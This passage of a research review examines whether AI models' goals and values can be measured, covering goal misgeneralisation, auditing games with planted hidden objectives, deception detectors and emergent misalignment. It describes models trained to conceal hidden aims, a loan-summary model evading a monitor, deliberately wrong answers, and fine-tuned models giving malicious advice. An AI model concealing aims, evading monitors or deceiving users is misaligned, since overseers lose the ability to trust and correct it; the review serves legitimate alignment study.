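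Everitt and colleagues also ask how precisely an evaluator should describe a goal. Wanting to win a tennis match is different from wanting to win it quickly, but a player may behave the same way either way. In the block world, they settle this by deciding what counts as a return. But they point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short. A model that measures each block twice could be making a poor attempt to build the tallest tower or a good attempt to build a fairly tall one in few steps. Its score of 0.6 measures only its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

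### Later models that explore too little

The developers of these eight models have since released much stronger ones. Studies from 2026 still find that language models gather too little information, but these studies don't adjust for ability the way Everitt and colleagues did.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two peers, one better than the other. A standard algorithm for such problems mostly chose the better peer and occasionally tried the other. The language-model agents usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. The paper concludes that they have no innate capability to explore and reliably find the better option. But the same behaviour could come from agents that can compare two peers but don't when they have other work to do. Distinguishing these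 explanations would require testing the comparison on its own.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. This stated intention did not correlate with how novel or rare their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground the choices covered. When a model was given a tool that estimated uncertainty, all three correlations became positive. This suggests that the model had lacked a way to tell which choices would be informative, and so that at least part of the problem was ability.

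### The useless key

In their grid-world study, Arghal and colleagues made the task simple enough to compare every move with the best possible one, rather than estimating ability from subtasks. Their agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time, with instructions to reach the target in as few steps as possible. When the researchers had earlier tried hiding parts of the grid, the model kept doubling back and walking towards dead ends it had already seen, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model. Both rarely reasoned about their earlier moves. With the whole grid visible, the agent didn't need to remember or explore anything.

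The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. Every move the agent made on open floors was on a shortest path, but only 66.6% of its moves in the mazes were. Average accuracy also fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

The researchers then altered the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the target. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's results. An agent that habitually headed for the top right corner, for example, would have done much worse on some of the altered grids. Changing "+" to "plus" to test whether a model is really adding relies on the same reasoning.

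Some further grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the target in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. A third set of grids had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would do so in about half.

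The 75% figure describes a small number of mistakes, since about 97% of the agent's moves in those grids were optimal, and some of the mistakes would have gone towards the key by chance. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and doesn't always suppress that association in favour of the assigned goal. The prompt may also explain the behaviour. It described at some length how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must get the key before it can open a door. A model that misapplied this advice would also move towards a useless key. Replacing the key with an object that the prompt never mentions, such as a coin, would help separate the two explanations.

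### What the probes recovered

An agent that takes a wrong turn may have misread the grid, in which case the move could still be a sensible step towards where the agent represents the target. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations. A small neural network probe classified up to 75.7% of squares correctly, on the 11 by 11 grids, compared with only 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The better probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the target, but the square it rated most likely was, on average, less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

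They also tried to read the agent's coming moves from the same activations. The results changed once the model had reasoned about its next step:

| What the probe recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Before the model reasoned, the probe also got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid towards the immediate choice. But a probe that detected only that the target was somewhere to the lower right would easily beat random guessing, so these figures are weak evidence of a detailed plan.

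On average, 57.9% of the agent's bad moves were optimal on the map the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the recovered map is also a poor guide to what the model knows. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the true grid better than the recovered map, so the model must have been using information that the probe missed. Moves that were wrong on the map were usually right on the true grid (86.6% of the time on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest).

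The probes also don't show that the model uses the information they found. When the researchers patched activations from a grid with a different start or target into a single layer, the agent's move never changed in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once did change it. But patching every layer across the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where or how the model represents its goal.

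### The agent that ran past the coin

The useless key has a precedent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained game-playing agents by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system to earn more reward. One agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless.

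Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting stuck or falling into a pit would have been a failure of capability instead.

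Counting coins is a bad way to detect whether an agent is pursuing the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference could easily come from better skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and the trained agent did run straight past coins.

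Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tightened the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* by requiring that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, it might have failed for lack of ability. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well.

In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully round the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It would score below zero for the intended goal on the formula from the block world, because it did much worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and they classed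 that as a failure of capability.

The agent could see the penalties, so in principle it had enough information to notice the mistake. It is less clear that it could work out the right order by trial and error, as the stricter definition seems to require, because exploring is a different ability from moving around and copying a partner.

A simpler example comes from Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind. Shah and colleagues showed it ten worked dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" After they told it that 6 was 6, it answered 8. It could do the sum, but it had picked up the goal of asking at least one question first.

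Researchers set up many of these cases to produce the failure, so the cases are weak evidence of how often it happens. In CoinRun, placing the coin at a random location in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it, but this fix requires someone to think of moving the coin.

Even when an agent clearly has the wrong goal, it can be hard to tell which goal it has. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right, or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right". But the critic, a part of the agent's network that estimated future reward and helped train the part that chose the moves, gave its highest values when the agent was at the wall, which suggests "reach the wall" instead.

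## Can a model's overall aim be inferred from its behaviour or its internal states?

Researchers narrowed the CoinRun agent's goal to a few candidates by moving the coin and opening the wall. They couldn't have narrowed it to one from behaviour alone, however many more levels they had built. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying how a machine might learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent.

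They describe an agent as a pair. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy* π, which is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. A pair explains the agent's behaviour if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

### Three explanations of one route

Suppose a robot in a maze can turn left or right at each of three junctions. It turns left, right and left, the only one of the eight possible routes that leads to a charger. At least three pairs of aim and competence would explain this.

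| Explanation | Reward for reaching the charger | How the robot chooses | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent seeker of R | 1 | Takes the route with the highest reward | Left, right, left |
| Perfectly perverse seeker of −R | −1 | Takes the route with the lowest reward | Left, right, left |
| No goal | 0 | Follows the rule "left, right, left", whatever the reward | Left, right, left |

One obvious test is to move the charger so that the robot has to turn right, right and left to reach it. The competent robot and the perverse one would both go to the new place. A robot whose whole rule was "left, right, left" would not, but its rule may also cover the new maze. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so no further test is possible, and all three explanations still fit. Every reward function is compatible with every policy,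 because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy.

All three explanations predict the same routes, so the choice between them matters mainly to someone who wants to use the inferred goal for something else, such as an engineer building a faster robot with the same goal. If she infers R, the new robot will head for the charger, and if she infers −R, it will keep away. Whatever robot she builds, it will fall short on at least one goal that fits the evidence, by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

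### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The perverse robot is barely more complex than the competent one, although most people would dismiss it at once, perhaps because it seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and the two minus signs that distinguish the perverse robot from the competent one add almost nothing to that length. No pair that explains a policy can be much simpler than the policy itself, because one short instruction, applying p to R, produces the policy from the pair. The no-goal pair is about as simple as a pair can be, since it is just the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward.

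The no-goal robot doesn't need an enormous list of turns to handle a million mazes, because it can follow the one-line rule "take the shortest route to the charger". The explanations with and without a goal then contain the same instructions. They differ only in whether some part of those instructions counts as a goal, which can't be determined from the length of the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is probably longer than these odd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reasonable languages aren't like that.

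People nevertheless often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Evaluators of an AI system need such assumptions too. Knowing how developers trained the system isn't enough, because training that rewards reaching the charger rewards all three robots equally.

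One reply is that a program that maximises a number is the same as one that minimises its negative, just written in different notation, which would make the perverse robot less of a worry. The explanation that the system has no goal is harder to dismiss. One of the two engineers sometimes favoured this explanation, saying that their coding agent wanted nothing.

### What an experimenter can find out

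An observer can learn much more from experiments by assuming that the agent always makes the best choice for its goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this assumption and let the experimenter choose the mazes. In one of their examples, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square, x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows. The experimenter can find out which explanation is right by moving the walls. In one altered maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which also shows how the two rewards compare.

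An experimenter who can design any environment at all can measure the reward of every state the agent might be in. She first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and runs a knockout tournament to find its favourite. Another tournament finds the state it likes least. For each remaining state s, she then offers the agent a choice between having s for certain and taking a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. At the value of α where the agent is indifferent,

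$$R(s) = \alpha R_{\min} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\max}.$$

If that value is 0.3, then the worth of s is 70% of the way from that of the worst state to that of the best. She can search for all these values at once, halving the range each time. With 100 states and a precision of one hundredth, this takes about twenty experiments.

Even this experimenter can't rule out that the agent gets the same reward everywhere. Such an agent has no reason to prefer any action, so it might do anything, including exactly what an agent seeking x would do. She rules out the perverse robot only by assuming from the start that the agent chooses well.

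An agent's rewards are also harder to infer accurately when the experimenter has less freedom to change its environment. Amin and Singh simulated an agent on grids of 100 squares, with rewards from 0 to 10, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. The best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5 on the square whose reward it estimated least accurately.

A language model fits these assumptions badly. It often chooses worse actions than it could, as the grid-world agent did, and an evaluator can't create every situation it might encounter. It may also recognise that it is being tested.

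### Two treatments

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can learn from past behaviour in this case. They assume that the agent tries to maximise a known quantity, and that it has correct beliefs about what each decision leads to in the setting where it was observed.

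In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two in five patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Half of these patients do well on A, and all of them do well on B. Among the other patients, a third do well on either treatment. Overall, 40% do well on A and 60% on B, so the AI chooses B.

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take another drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nobody has seen how the other three-fifths of patients respond to A or B once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI's beliefs about them could favour either treatment:

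| | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients so far | 40% | 60% |
| With the other drug, if the AI's beliefs favour B | 20% | 80% |
| With the other drug, if the AI's beliefs favour A | 80% | 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen. The AI's estimate of B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

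She can rule out a decision only if the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for that decision. This is more likely when the new conditions were already common. If nine in ten patients had that blood pressure naturally, and had responded in the same way, at least 90% would do well on B and at most 55% on A, so the AI would certainly not choose A. Watching the AI in several different settings also narrows the range. But if the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed, and the change could be anything, no past behaviour rules out any decision.

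All of this assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal. If the AI instead has its own notion of health, and the observer knows nothing about how that notion relates to the recorded outcomes, B's advantage could be anything from −100 to +100 points. If the AI agrees with at least 90% of the records that show a patient doing well, the range narrows to between −64 and +82 points. So when a prediction fails, the observer can't easily tell whether she misjudged the AI's goal or its beliefs.

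A developer could also train the AI to answer questions honestly and then ask it what its aim is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this approach. In the paper's example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but they have no record of sunshine. Training might produce an AI that gives its own best guess about the sun, or one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as correct. Both get every checkable question right, so feedback that depends only on behaviour can't guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is never wrong. Training may well produce an honest AI anyway, but the developer has no record to check its report of its own aim against, just as she has none for sunshine.

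### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Even if behaviour can't single out one goal, it may still show how well a particular goal fits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines goal-directedness by this fit. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought talk of goals was justified when it helps with prediction.

To test a goal, they build a set of predictors. Each predictor describes an agent that achieves the goal to a certain degree and is otherwise as random as possible, so the set includes clumsy pursuers of the goal as well as perfect ones. They then take the predictor that best fits the agent's actual behaviour and compare it with random guessing. For a single decision D with n options, the score is

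$$MEG_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} E_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right].$$

Here U is the goal, π is the agent's real policy and π′ is a predictor. MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end. The mouse can smell which end, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random scores 0.

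A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. A policy that always makes the worst choice for a goal is as predictable from that goal as one that always makes the best choice. The perverse robot is an example. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance. This amounts to assuming that agents try to get what they want, which is the sort of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann thought an observer had to add.

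The measure also can't always distinguish an end from a means. If an agent can influence a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one. For example, if the coding agent could help its users only by making tests pass, it would score at least as high for making tests pass as for helping users.

MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness depends heavily on which variables the evaluator chooses to examine. Any agent that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so they warn that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative. If the agent pursues something the evaluator didn't think to include, the score may be misleadingly low. The researchers recommend treating the score as a measure of the evidence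 for goal-directedness, so that a low score means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence.

### Missing cheese, cream cheese and another mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard draw a stronger conclusion, that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively at all. One of their objections concerns a maze with the cheese removed. All routes are then equally good, and a mouse hunting for cheese may look the same as one wandering about. The formula gives every mouse a score of 0 for the goal of getting cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every way of behaving is equally goal-directed. But if the score measures evidence, 0 is correct, because behaviour in a maze without cheese provides no evidence of whether the mouse can get cheese or tries to. An evaluator who wants to find out should test the mouse with cheese in the maze.

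Their objection about how precisely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece. It may want to stop being hungry, or to claim the cheese now and eat it later. It might or might not accept cream cheese. An experimenter can distinguish any two of these goals by finding a situation where they lead to different behaviour. But she can always add another detail to a goal, and it would be impractical to specify one so precisely that no such question remained.

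An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the same difficulty in the measure itself. An agent on a grid had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The researchers extended the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy for each version. As the goal grew, the policy's score for that goal fell, because success became easier and so provided less evidence of deliberate pursuit. But when the researchers searched for whichever goal fitted best, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. An observer who didn't know the real goal would therefore have concluded that the agent was pursuing only those squares.

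Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other, so each one's decision depends on the other's. This creates a loop, and the standard method requires a diagram of causes without loops. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, the other mouse has to consider what its rival believes about it. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which limits the use of these methods for AI agents that deal with people and with each other.

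These objections show that the score is relative to a stated goal, a stated set of variables and a model of the situation, but they don't rule out that aims are objective. How well a straight line fits data also depends on which line is drawn, but two people with the same line and data will calculate the same fit. Likewise, two laboratories that ran the same mouse in the same corridor should both get about 0.19 for the goal of reaching the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this when they say that such a measurement reveals a relation between a system and a modelling framework, and they allow that the measures may be useful in practice.

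The objections don't establish that aims are objective either. Several goals might predict a system's behaviour equally well, and whether one of them is the real goal depends partly on philosophical theories of what it is to want something. An evaluator making a local claim can avoid this problem by stating the goal and conditions. To make a claim about an overall aim, she would have to list goals and variables that cover everything the system does, and she couldn't tell from the measure whether she had left one out.

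### Looking inside

An evaluator can examine every number inside an AI system as well as observe its behaviour, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this helps. Systems that are built very differently can pursue the same goal, so a probe that detects the goal in one may fail in another. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. A mouse might represent only "something yellow" and still be searching for cheese, because in its world the yellow thing is cheese.

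To support their doubts, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, although the weights must contain this information because they determine how the network sorts any input. An evaluator could probably have told the two groups apart by running the networks on examples from both tasks. The experiment shows that a goal may be hard to read from raw weights with a simple classifier. Patching activations, as in the studies of addition, is a stronger method.

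The harder problem is knowing what to look for. In the grid-world experiments, the researchers had chosen the target and placed it on the map themselves, but nobody has a comparable map of the overall aims a model might have.

### Chocolate in every recipe

Researchers have planted a hidden aim in a model to test whether auditors could discover it. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes one such test, an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about *reward models*, which score another model's outputs during training. Two of these beliefs were that reward models rate recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and that they penalise the use of a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. They then trained the model to hide the beliefs, and researchers tried to discover its hidden objective.

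A model that wants high scores is a good test case for overall aims, because that one goal would explain otherwise unrelated behaviour. If the model believed that adding chocolate to recipes and avoiding a particular feature of Kotlin both raised its scores, it would have a reason to do both, even when the recipe was for a curry. An auditor who noticed only the chocolate would have found just a quirk in the model's recipes.

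*Diff Mining* looks for such objectives by comparing the scores (logits) that a model gives to possible next words with and without the extra training. The words it picked out for this model included "Kotlin" and "chocolate". When the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text as input, the words included colours. This matched another planted belief, that Spanish answers get higher ratings if they contain a colour word.

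These are striking clues, but an auditor still has to infer a belief about ratings from "chocolate", and then infer from that belief that the model wants high ratings. The researchers who matched the words to the beliefs already had the list of 52. Without it, an auditor might instead conclude that someone had trained the model on a cooking website.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends this approach to 56 models with different hidden behaviours, some obvious and some subtle. The models were trained not to confess, and an AI investigator built for the study tried different auditing tools on them. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the investigator much. White-box tools, which examine a model's internal states, were sometimes useful, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, which use only the model's answers. The most effective black-box tools used other models to write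 a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation.

Success also depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a success rate from such a test partly reflects the method used. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Models were also harder to audit when they had been better trained not to confess.

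*Distill to Detect* (2026), which amplifies hidden biases to make them easier to find, illustrates how much help auditors usually get. Its auditors knew from their instructions to look for some kind of biased preference, but they didn't know its topic, or even whether it concerned animals or drinks. To succeed, they had to name the exact preference, such as owls or Fanta. Reporting only that the model seemed biased counted as a failure.

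An unknown aim would be harder to find than one planted for a test. In these tests, the auditor knows that there may be something to find and roughly what kind of thing it is. The planted aim is also easy to describe, since somebody stated it in a sentence before the audit began, but an aim that a model picked up in ordinary training might not match any human concept as closely. A planted behaviour usually comes from a separate round of training too, so an auditor can compare the model with an earlier version that lacks it. If an aim develops gradually over the whole of training, there may be no such version.

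Auditors also need to know when to stop looking, because an ordinary model may have no hidden aim to find. Tests in which every model has a planted aim can't show how often an auditor would report one that wasn't there. But these tests may be harder than auditing an ordinary model in one respect, because Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its beliefs, and a model with an unplanned aim might not hide it.

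### When does a false statement count as deception?

Some researchers hope to detect a dangerous aim indirectly, with a *deception detector* that shows when a model is trying to mislead someone. Testing such a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough of these examples. The paper focuses on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

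Many things mislead without attempting to. A stick insect fools birds by the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be tricking its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will believe.

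It is often unclear which of these cases an AI system fits. Researchers trained one model to summarise loan applications for another model, which made the decision. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may have acquired a reflex to be harsher about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they think someone would have to investigate.

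Role-play can also make a model's aim hard to infer from its behaviour. In one test from MASK, a set of scenarios meant to measure how often models lie, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. Like an actor on stage, though, Gemini may not have been trying to deceive anyone. When the researchers asked it who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an engineer. But the question itself may have prompted it to notice that the scene was artificial, so its answer doesn't establish what it recognised while playing the part.

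Another test asks a model a multiple-choice question about viruses and adds that a correct answer will help the user make a biological weapon. The model is supposed to reply with only a letter. A wrong answer to a question it normally gets right looks like a deliberate lie, but Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to reveal this, unless it lacked the ability to keep quiet.

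A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. This looked more like a mistake the researchers had caused than a lie. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. With most of the MASK prompts, Gemini readily dropped its role when told it could stop role-playing. So an evaluator can't assume that a model believes in one conversation what it said in another.

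An evaluator who labels an answer as deceptive is therefore already making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which the detector was supposed to reveal. This difficulty is greatest for claims about an overall aim. She can test a claim about a particular answer by varying the situation, as she would to check whether a model is really adding. If the loan model became less harsh about the disfavoured nationalities whenever the monitor was absent, that would be some evidence that its language was directed at the monitor. Smith and colleagues also recommend tests that change what a model believes about its situation, though they expect such tests to take a lot of work.

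One proposal is to look for statements that a model knows to be false, without asking whether it wants to mislead anyone. Such statements should be much easier to produce, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a character's lines in a story count.

Another option is to label examples using the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, labelling its answer deceptive is fairly safe. But researchers who labelled all their examples this way would mark every unspoken deception as honest, and a detector that only detected talk of deception would score perfectly on those examples. Current models are much less capable when they can't write out their reasoning, so the method may be reasonable for now. Future models might be able to plan a deception without writing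 it down, and people most want a detector for those models.

Researchers can also train deception into a model, as Marks and colleagues did with false beliefs. One such model learned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. Its trainers know what they taught it and when it will do so, but they still can't say that it is trying to make Alice believe anything.

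## Do language models have values that hold across contexts?

Even without a hidden aim, a model may have values, in the sense that it ranks outcomes in much the same order whatever it is doing. Anyone who knew the ranking could then predict the model's choices on untested tasks. Economists describe such a ranking with a *utility function*, which gives higher numbers to preferred outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to 23 language models and concluded that value systems had already emerged in them. This is a global claim, because a single function is supposed to explain a model's choices about everything from kayaks to asteroid strikes.

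### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The researchers therefore treated a fixed letter as indifference and counted it as a 50–50 split, which made the utility functions fit the choices better.

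To turn choices into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility varies a little from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right).$$

Here m is an outcome's average utility, v is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1.0, 0.4 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 66% of the time, and the first over the third 84% of the time. If the researchers had asked the model about only the first two pairs, they could test the fit by asking about the third.

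Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences *coherent* if it can compare any two outcomes and its choices don't form a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples on average. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. More capable models also had firmer preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices better.

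Other tests gave similar results. As models improved, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The rankings were stable across seven languages, when the questions contained typing errors, and when they were asked in the middle of a long software log.

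Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright.

At least part of the rise in coherence could be a gain in competence. The study included models with as few as half a billion parameters, and a model that can barely read two options and reply with a letter will choose inconsistently whatever its values are.

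### Training on insecure code

Researchers can also test for something that holds across contexts by changing a model and seeing how far the change spreads. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

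*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls from that work. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that was presented as educational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the second control used the same vulnerable code and changed only its stated purpose, to material for a security course, so flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The models seem to have learned something about the sort of character who would give flawed code to an unsuspecting user.

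The effect can be large, even when the training data isn't code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of its answers that counted as misaligned from zero to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* shows that a small set of directions in a model's activations helps to cause the broad misalignment that follows fine-tuning on bad data. These directions existed before the fine-tuning, and four unrelated kinds of bad training data had them in common. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. In a model that had never had the bad training, misalignment rose the more strongly they were added, to as much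 as 45.4%.

It is less clear why training produces such a broad change when a narrow one would do. *Follow the Gradient* reports one proposal, that the broad solution is more stable and fits the training data better than a narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to find a solution that did as well on the narrow task but was less harmful elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also found that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly. That fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out something already present in the model, though *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

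All of this could happen without the model acquiring an overall aim of doing harm. Most of the fine-tuned Llama model's answers still didn't count as misaligned, and Zhang and colleagues found that the damage varied across questions. A model that behaved well most of the time to hide a harmful aim would be unlikely to give openly malicious advice in two answers out of five.

The model's dishonesty and bad advice also responded differently to intervention. When the researchers pushed the Llama model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, its MASK score rose to 79.4%, well above its starting value, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2%. If a single aim had been producing both the dishonesty and the bad advice, one would expect them to recover together.

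*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the usual misalignment score shifts substantially when a different judge grades the same answers or the threshold for "misaligned" changes. The score also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability caused by training, which can lead a model to give dangerous advice too. The paper's benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

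### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues varied their prompts without giving the model a different task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the *deployment context*, the larger task within which a model makes a choice. In the neutral context, a model saw only the question. In the others, it had to choose A or B while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Models could reason briefly before choosing. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models.

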